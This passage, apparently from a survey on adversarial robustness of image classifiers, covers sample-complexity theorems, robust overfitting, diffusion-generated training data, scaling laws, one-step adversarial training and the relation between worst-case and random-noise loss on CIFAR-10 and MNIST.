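Yang and colleagues found that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is far more accurate on its training images than on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this pattern. The paper's wide residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost completely, even under attack. On test images, the network's accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with a small gap between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 photographs, though enough for ordinary learning, are too few for robust learning.

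### How many examples robust learning needs

They made the argument precise with an artificial task. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has d features. Feature i equals yθᵢ plus mean-zero, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, where y is the class and θ is a vector the learner doesn't know.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 features, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner can multiply the features of a single training example by its label and use the results as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example of class +1, the classifier's score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The noise in each feature is five times as large as the signal, but it mostly cancels over 10,000 features, so clean error is below 0.1%.

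An attacker with radius 0.25 moves every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700, and most of it is noise copied from the single training example. The attack lowers the score by about 10,200, so the classifier is wrong about half the time. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and error under attack is also below 0.1%.

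Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for noise of order d^(1/4), the number of examples needed for robust learning lies between ε²√d / log d and ε²√d, up to constants. At this noise level, one example is still enough for 1% clean error. With fewer examples than the lower bound, every learning method is wrong about half the time under attack, because θ remains so uncertain that one fixed shift can make the two classes look alike.

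A second task has features that are always +1 or −1, like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and then one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on MNIST by replacing the network's first layer with fixed thresholds. The network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under attack. At radius 0.1, the thresholds gave close to the best published robustness even with standard training. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds made no significant difference. Most later work on extra data concerns CIFAR-10 and harder datasets.

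Eight years later, a theorem appeared that seems to say the opposite. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory fixes a class of two-way classifiers and asks how many examples guarantee a low error with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. The answer depends on the class's VC dimension V, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack, then a number of examples of order

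(V + ln(1/p)) / a

is enough to learn one with worst-case error at most a, except with probability p. Ordinary learning needs the same order of examples.

Their method takes every possible subset of the training examples and, for each, finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors under attack. These classifiers then vote. To bound the error, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each example in turn and let q be the number of examples that the vote trained on the others gets wrong under attack. For each of these, they fix one perturbed copy that causes the failure. Any classifier trained with the original example must get this copy right, so a classifier that errs on r of the copies was trained without any of the r corresponding examples. Only a fraction 2^(−r) of subsets omit all r. Yet at least one subset in sixteen gives a classifier that errs on q/5 or more of the copies, and a class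 of dimension V can produce only a limited number of different error patterns. Together, these facts imply that q is at most 60V, however many perturbations are allowed.

Both theorems can be true because the new one covers the hardest distribution for a given class, where ordinary learning already needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, V. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, while the task of Schmidt and colleagues needs one example for ordinary learning and at most on the order of √d, or 100, for robust learning. Both numbers are far below the general bound, so the bound does not determine the difference between them. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning for particular distributions.

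The voting classifier also need not belong to the original class, whereas PGD training looks for a single network within it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some classes, even one of VC dimension one, no method that must choose a member of the class can learn robustly. Exact voting takes 2^m training runs for m examples, so it is useful for proofs but impractical for training. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much extra data photographs require. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of over 600,000 training images of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

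### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Longer adversarial training on the same images can widen the gap between training and test performance under attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting and observed it on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. Standard networks can usually be trained for very long without a similar decline in test accuracy.

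Training usually starts with large weight updates and cuts their size sharply at set points. Accuracy under attack typically jumps right after the first cut, then falls over the following epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). In the CIFAR-10 runs that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports, the first cut comes at epoch 100. For training with ten-step PGD, it reports accuracy under ten-step PGD of 46.7% at the best point and 39.9% at the end. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.2%, so tracking it alone would have missed the decline.

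The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training instead of the last ones. Choosing that point by test accuracy would bias the result, so a common procedure, described by Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeps the weights with the highest score. Rice, Wong and Kolter also tried regularization and data augmentation, but no single technique improved significantly on early stopping. They found that double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow, occurs in adversarially trained networks but doesn't account for the overfitting.

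The PGD-trained network from "Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" reached 85.34% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 53.42% under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. TRADES scored 84.92% and 53.08%, with a network half as wide and a perturbation radius slightly below 8/255. Some of TRADES's earlier advantage over PGD training may therefore have come from when training was stopped.

### Unlabelled and generated images

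If a shortage of images causes the overfitting, more images should help, and they may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split worst-case error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part depends only on whether the prediction changes within the ball, so it can be estimated from unlabelled images. They proved that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and their method improved accuracy under attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

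More training data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that as the training set grows, the clean accuracy of robust models can rise, fall, or fall and then recover. It builds on a proof by Chen and others that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. On CIFAR-10, however, extra images have raised both clean and worst-case accuracy.

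The table shows this progress at radius 8/255. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic residual network, so WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide. The last row comes from Wu and colleagues, and the others come from RobustBench.

| Year | Network | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
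| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
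| 2025 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The two rows for 2020 give the clearest comparison, because both come from the same paper and use the same architecture. Extra photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and accuracy under attack by 8.7 points. This supports Raghunathan and colleagues' view that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from limited data.

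Generated images then replaced the photographs. Most come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can turn pure noise into new ones. By 2021, a network trained with 100 million generated images was slightly more accurate under attack than one trained with the extra photographs, but less accurate on clean images. The 2023 network, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used half as many images from a newer diffusion model and scored more than four points higher on both clean and attacked images. Differences in training settings may also have contributed.

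Images from the 2023 recipe's generator can be more useful for training than the real ones, even though the generator learned only from CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that compares small patches of an image with one another, on different mixtures of real and generated images. It scored 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under 40-step PGD when trained on real images alone, and 94.40% and 73.77% when nine in ten training images were generated. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well, at 94.41% and 73.56%.

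It is unclear why generated images help. The usual explanation is their quality, but Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that this is the main factor, since generated images are also easier to classify than real ones. They trained the classifier to make its internal representations resemble those of the diffusion model. Without any generated images, this raised a WideResNet-34-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% on clean images and from 55.27% to 57.71% under AutoAttack. The gains were smaller for a mid-sized vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, which improved by 0.8 points to 95.13% on clean images and by 0.7 points to 72.03% under AutoAttack. A diffusion model evidently learns things about CIFAR-10 that adversarial training alone doesn't learn from the same 50,000 images.

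Most of these recipes use the TRADES objective, and extra data has changed the effect of raising the weight on its robustness term. In the 2019 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a higher weight lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images and found that raising the weight from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

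### A scaling law and its ceiling

Is it enough, then, to keep adding images and enlarging the network? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind that researchers use to plan the training of language models:

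loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow, but E remains no matter how large both become. The quality of the generated images changes both B and E, so the formula can also predict the result for a perfect generator.

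The fit indicated that the 2023 network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million. With high-quality images, it was best to increase network size and data at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train the WideResNet-94-16 in the table on 500 million images, 300 million of them different generated ones.

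The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with a perfect generator and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹. The estimate could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and assumes WideResNets trained with the methods of the time. The vision transformer, a different architecture, has already done 1.3 points better, but so small a lead is consistent with the prediction of slow progress.

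The predicted ceiling could be below 100% because the formula is wrong or because some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming the people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's figure was 85.31%.

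Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

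The agreement between the two figures near 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only three judges, all from the team that made the prediction. They also did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of the clean ones. The attack therefore did not cause all their errors. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the judges saw only images on which the network had failed, so this correction could only raise the score.

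Still, the examples show that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in some CIFAR-10 photographs, so the assumption that perturbations never change the correct answer fails for those images. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown the same for MNIST at 0.3, with a much higher success rate.

### The best scores and the remaining cost in clean accuracy

As of late 2026, the ViT-L/2 from Wu and colleagues appears to have the highest published scores at 8/255, with 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. It has roughly as many weights as a WideResNet-70-16. Much of its lead came from long training. It scored 94.75% and 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and reached its final figures after 10,000.

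RobustBench did not list this network in April 2026 and ranked the WideResNet-94-16 first. The second entry was the same WideResNet with an operation called MeanSparse inserted after training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been the record. Its accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%, under an attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smoother operation when computing gradients. The vision transformer has no such added operation, but its 74.97% is also only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so its small lead needs checking too.

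The most robust network's clean accuracy of 95.76% is higher than the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from standard training in 2017, but standard training has also improved. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a best clean accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The most robust network therefore makes 424 errors on 10,000 clean images, compared with 50 for the best standard network.

That comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with those of architecture and pretraining. Bunzel therefore compared each of 96 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. For the 41 networks compared with one of exactly the same architecture, the difference was 7.92 points.

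RobustBench's entries show that the extremes of Bunzel's ranges are weak evidence about PGD training. The gap in clean accuracy from the best standard network ranges from 4.27 to 54.77 points. The largest gap is for a five-layer network trained for provable robustness, which has 44.73% clean accuracy. The smallest is for a combination of a robust and a standard network that scores 95.23%, though Bunzel attributes it to a similar combination, MixedNUTS, which scores 95.19%. Among exact matches, the smallest gap is 2.18 points. This fits a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 1.35%, so it was not robust. Two captions in *VanillaBench* also conflict with its own tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

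Following one architecture over time is more informative. Bunzel gives 96.0% as the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training. The 2019 network trained with unlabelled photographs was 6.3 points below this. A 2023 network trained with 20 million generated images was 3.6 points below, with 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another 2023 network, trained with 10 million generated images, was only 2.3 points below, but its accuracy under attack was lower, at 63.89%. RobustBench's own standard WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, and using it as the baseline would make each gap 1.2 points smaller. However, the standard networks were not trained on generated images. With the same data they might be more accurate, and adversarial training would then reduce accuracy by more than these gaps suggest.

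### Training at several radii

All these scores are for a network trained against attacks at one radius. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at different radii and tested each version at all of those radii with 20-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
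| 0 (standard training) | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Random radii | 87.59% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% |
| Random radii, radius given to the network | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Training at random radii gave better clean accuracy than training at 8/255, but lower accuracy at that radius. Hou and Liu's method, in the last row, also gives the network the radius as an input. A small added component uses the radius to rescale and shift the signals in each layer, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%. During training, the method draws radius zero more often than the others.

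The last row nearly matches or beats the best specialised network in every column, but the network uses one setting for clean images and another for images attacked at 8/255. A user who doesn't know whether an image has been altered has to choose a setting beforehand, and so still faces the usual trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones. The method saves storage and training time by replacing several specialised networks with a single set of weights.

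### Making one-step training work

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation per update as standard training. One-step training would avoid most of the extra computation, but in 2017 the accuracy of networks trained this way collapsed under PGD attacks.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedies found since 2020. Wong and others added a random start before the single step, and later work used larger random starts and stopped clipping the result to the ball. Other methods penalise the network when its input gradients point in different directions at nearby points, or adapt the step size during training.

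Teymourian and colleagues also examined a collapsed network that had trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was high at some step sizes but dropped sharply at others, including 2/255. The network had learned to withstand steps of particular lengths, but smaller steps in the same direction could still make it misclassify images. Their method therefore draws a random step size for each pixel, up to a limit. It lowers the limit when the gradient at the perturbed image stops agreeing with the gradient at the starting point, a sign that the loss has begun to curve. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, a closely related measure of agreement began to fall about 50 weight updates before accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly diverged.

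RobustBench includes two 18-layer networks from 2020 that were trained with one-step methods. The first has an accuracy of 83.34% on clean images and 43.21% under AutoAttack, and the second has 79.84% and 43.93%. The second network's accuracy under AutoAttack is within 0.11 points of that of the much larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, but its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower.

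## 2019 to 2021: measuring loss under random perturbations inside the ball

PGD training lowers the highest loss that an attacker can find in the ball around an image. The average loss in the ball can't exceed the true maximum, so if training brought that maximum close to zero, the average loss under random noise would be close to zero too. On CIFAR-10 the maximum stays far from zero, so this limit is too loose to show whether PGD training helps or hurts under random noise.

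### Why random noise does little damage

Suppose a network's score for the correct class is a weighted sum of pixel values. The worst perturbation in the ball shifts every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A uniform random perturbation changes each pixel independently, with mean zero and variance ε²/3. The resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

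The worst shift is therefore √3 × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the standard deviation of the random shift. If one pixel has all the weight, this ratio is only 1.7. If all the weights have the same size, it is √(3d), about 48 on MNIST and 96 on CIFAR-10. (The simplified network that told a 7 from a 1 had equal weights, and its two shifts were 47 and 0.97.) If the weights vary like draws from a normal distribution, the ratios are a fifth lower, at 39 and 77. The radius cancels out, so shrinking the ball doesn't change the ratio.

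### What a flatter loss can change

The loss is not a weighted sum of pixels, but near an image x a quadratic formula may come close to it:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the input gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Over uniform random draws, the gradient term averages zero because δ and −δ are equally likely. In the last term, products of two different pixel changes also average zero, while each squared change averages ε²/3. This gives

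average loss in the ball ≈ L(x) + (ε²/6) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_dd).

For the worst perturbation in a small ball, the gradient term matters most:

worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

So the gradient makes the loss vary from one random draw to the next without shifting its average. Only curvature shifts the average.

In the 7-or-1 example, adding the curvature term of 0.02 to the clean loss of 0.05 gives the average loss of about 0.07. The worst-case formula is much less accurate, predicting a loss of 2.3 when the true value is 44, because the loss gets steeper as the score falls. A small gradient at the clean image is therefore weak evidence of a low worst-case loss, as the FGSM-trained networks had already shown.

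Adversarial training shrinks the gradient. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that, on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, the gradient's squared length is one to two orders of magnitude smaller in adversarially trained networks than in undefended ones, which makes the gradient itself roughly three to ten times shorter. This should lower the worst-case loss, but by itself it does not lower the average loss.

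Reducing the curvature lowers the average loss towards the clean loss. Unless the curvature becomes negative, this can lower the average by no more than the gap between the two, which is 0.02 in the example. If flattening also raises the clean loss, the average includes that whole increase. In the extreme case, a network that gives all ten classes the same probability for every image has a flat loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

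Halving the network's score in the 7-or-1 example lowers its starting value to 1.5 and halves each pixel's influence. The sign of the score stays the same at every point in the ball, so the network's answers don't change. But the worst-case loss falls from 44 to 22, while the average loss rises from 0.07 to about 0.22. A network can therefore look better by one loss and worse by the other just because it has become less confident.

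### Distance to an error in a random direction

The comparison of ‖w‖₁ with ‖w‖₂ assumes a linear score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the argument to networks with curved decision boundaries. It compared the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label with that of the shortest one that does so along a random direction.

If the boundary is flat and the nearest point on it is at distance r, a line at angle θ to the shortest route meets the boundary at distance r/|cos θ|. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with |cos θ| typically around 1/√d. The distance to the boundary in a random direction is therefore about √d times the shortest distance, a factor of 28 on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10. This matches the √(3d) above, since the worst perturbation in the ball is √3 times as long as a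 typical random draw.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can combine m random directions in the most damaging way. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the shortest adversarial one. If m is 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is only ten times as long, which can still be too small to see. Random noise is mild because its direction isn't chosen to cause errors, and even limited control over the direction is enough to make it dangerous.

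The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues covers curved boundaries only if they bend slightly relative to r, the distance to the boundary. A ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it must be able to have a radius of at least 5(d/m) × r, which is over 15,000 times r for a single random direction on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues found the full curvature too difficult to measure, so they plotted two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these slices looked almost flat except where boundaries with different classes met.

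They tested the prediction on a small convolutional network for each dataset, using 1,000 images and random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input's dimensions. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.05 times the predicted one on MNIST and 1.01 to 1.10 times on CIFAR-10. The smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions on MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10, so these averages don't cover noise along a single random direction. The theorem also doesn't establish whether PGD training keeps the boundary flat.

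### Errors in Gaussian noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the argument in the other direction. They started from a network's error rate in noise and predicted how near the closest error should be. Their noise is Gaussian, which means that each pixel value shifts by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier with error rate μ in this noise, the nearest error is at ℓ2 distance

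−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. A network that fails on one in a hundred noisy images should therefore have an adversarial example very close to the clean one, even if its decision boundary has no strange features.

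To test this on trained networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the linear prediction. Training with Gaussian noise and training with PGD both raised σ and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on σ and PGD training on the distance. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues deviated most from the prediction, as its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate in noise implied.

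A theorem that holds for every classifier links its error rate in Gaussian noise to the distance between noisy images and the nearest error. If the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To keep the median distance at 0.5 or more with σ = 0.1, a network may misclassify at most about three noisy copies in ten million. Robustness around noisy images therefore requires very low error in noise, but low error doesn't guarantee it, because a network with few errors in noise can still have errors nearby. The theorem also doesn't establish how close the nearest error is to a clean image.

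Ford and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five.

| Training | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast | Fog | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.3% | 62.8% | 75.3% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 81.8% | 82.1% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 80.9% |
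| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 74.2% | 58.9% | 71.5% | 81.2% |

PGD training raised accuracy on images with shot noise by 23.5 points, even though it lowers accuracy on clean images. Training with noise raised accuracy more on both kinds of noise. Both methods greatly reduced accuracy on images with lowered contrast or added fog.

These results don't show that PGD training helps against noise inside the usual ball. A uniform draw from the ball of radius 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel value, less than a fifth of the σ = 0.1 in the worked example. Noise of that size does little harm to a network that has trained on it. Ford and colleagues report test accuracy of 95.5% for a network trained and tested at σ = 0.0125, 94.8% at σ = 0.025, and 77.5% at σ = 0.15. Noise inside the ball lowers the accuracy of a network with standard training far less than the shot noise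 in the table does, so PGD training can recover less accuracy.

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks does not hold on MNIST. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for standard training. In pepper noise, which conventionally turns random pixels black, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds in the PGD-trained network's first layer, which make the network highly nonlinear.

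The size of the pixel changes probably matters here, because the network's protection is specific to the ball it trained on. Uniform noise from the ball can't lift a black pixel over a threshold of 0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is unbounded and pushes about 5% of black pixels over it, which creates about 30 false specks on a digit with 600 black pixels.

Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick check on new defences. Several ImageNet defences that relied on gradient masking did no better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on them. The MNIST network would fail the same check, even though much of its ℓ∞ robustness has held up against years of attacks.

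### Attack success as an estimate of noise risk

Safety engineers often use attacks as a cautious substitute for noise tests. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, examined whether a successful attack gives any information about the risk from random perturbations of the same size. In one experiment, he tested each image with up to 700,000 random perturbations and counted it as a failure if any of them changed the label. Far fewer images failed this test than failed under attack, except at large radii.

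Rossolini also measured how much a random perturbation must point towards the attack before it becomes dangerous. Let v be the direction of a successful attack, scaled to length one. He draws Gaussian noise, adds κv to it and rescales the sum to the attack's size. At κ = 0 this is plain noise, and as κ grows the draws approach the attack. His reference point is κ = d^(1/4), about 7 on CIFAR-10, where he considers the draws still close to noise.

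The table gives his results for two standard CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255.

| Network and attack | Attack success | Errors at κ ≈ 7 | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, FGSM | 73.7% | 10% | 17 |
| ResNet-32, PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.2% | 44 |
| VGG-16, FGSM | 59.9% | 6.4% | 28 |
| VGG-16, PGD, 20 steps | 99.9% | 1.8% | 56 |

PGD fooled the ResNet-32 on every image, but only about 3% of the draws near the reference point did. A quarter of the draws succeeded only when κ reached 44, which puts the perturbation at about 52 degrees to the attack. A purely random direction is almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. FGSM succeeded less often than PGD, but the directions it found caused more errors when mixed with noise. PGD follows the details of the loss more closely and ends up in narrower regions. Rossolini also built an attack that averages gradients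 over noisy directions around its current perturbation. At κ ≈ 7, its best version raised the error rate on the ResNet-32 to 13%, far below its 93% success rate as an attack.

The draws at κ ≈ 7 count as noise only under a generous definition. They lean towards the attack about seven times as much as a random direction typically leans towards or away from it, and fewer than one in a trillion draws of plain noise would lean as much. On the other hand, rescaling the largest pixel change to ε leaves the typical change less than half as large as in a uniform draw from the ball. The 3% shows that success under PGD reveals little about the error rate under uniform noise, but because of these two differences it is not an estimate of that rate.

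This is compatible with what Ford and colleagues found. Take two images for which a linear classifier's nearest errors are 0.04 and 0.1 away in ℓ2 distance. If the classifier spreads its weight evenly over the pixels, an attack of radius 8/255 reaches both errors, because it can move an image by up to 1.74. Under uniform noise from the same ball, the formula gives error rates of 1.4% for the first image and about 2 in 100 million for the second. The attack succeeds on both images, although their error rates in noise differ by a factor of nearly a million. The error rate in noise predicts the distance to the nearest error, but an attack's success at a fixed radius is a much weaker guide to the error rate in noise. Rossolini tested only networks with standard training, so the figures don't show whether attacks are a better guide for PGD-trained ones.

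### A scale from average to worst-case loss

Rice and colleagues proposed to measure what lies between the average and the maximum, using a single formula with an adjustable exponent. For one image, they define the q-norm of the loss as

‖L‖_q = ( average over δ of L(x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q),

and then average it over the test images. At q = 1 this is the average loss in the ball. A larger q gives more weight to perturbations with high losses, and as q goes to infinity the norm approaches the worst-case loss.

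How fast it gets there depends on the volume of the high-loss region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 10 in a small part of the ball and 0.1 everywhere else.

| Share of the ball with loss 10 | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

An exponent of 10 is enough to detect a high-loss region that fills a thousandth of the ball, but not one that fills 1 part in 10¹⁰⁰. Regions this small are common in thousands of dimensions. For example, restricting each of 3,072 values to one half of its range leaves about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the ball.

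The obvious way to estimate the norm is to draw random perturbations, raise each loss to the power q, average the results and take the q-th root. For large q, the estimate depends almost entirely on the highest losses, which random draws hardly ever find. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling, a technique that physicists developed to compare energies. Let z(t) be the average of L^t over the ball, so that z(0) = 1. The slope of ln z(t) is the average of ln L, taken over draws that favour each perturbation in proportion to L^t. Adding up the slopes from t = 0 to t = q gives ln z(q), and dividing by q gives

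ln ‖L‖_q = average of ln L, with t spread evenly between 0 and q.

The estimate of the norm is then the geometric mean of the sampled losses.

The sampler starts from a uniform random perturbation and raises t in equal steps. At each step, it moves the perturbation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats it as a particle. The particle gets a random push, and the gradient steers it towards higher losses, more strongly as t grows. If the particle reaches the edge of the ball, it bounces back. A final accept-or-reject rule corrects for errors in the simulated motion, so that the samples follow the intended distribution. The procedure resembles PGD with added randomness, but PGD only maximizes the loss, while this procedure also accounts for how much of the ball has each loss.

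Random draws and path sampling had roughly the same budget, 2,000 draws or steps per image on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Their estimates agreed at q = 1. At q = 1,000, for a standard CIFAR-10 network, random draws gave 1.2 and path sampling gave 5.0. When the exponent is this large, the random-draw estimate is close to the highest loss among the draws, so the worst of 500 random perturbations had a loss of about 1.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for PGD.

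Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as the better one, which is reasonable for random draws because they underestimate the norm on average. Path sampling isn't guaranteed to underestimate it, and is exact only with unlimited samples. In a short run, the particle probably lags behind as t rises, which would make the path sampling estimates too low as well.

### Average and worst-case loss after PGD training

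Rice and colleagues compared three networks on each dataset, using a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, slightly below 8/255. The noise-trained networks minimised the average loss over random perturbations. The researchers used path sampling to estimate the values in the q columns. The last column gives the loss reached by a long PGD attack.

| Dataset and training | q = 1 (average) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst case (PGD) |
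|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
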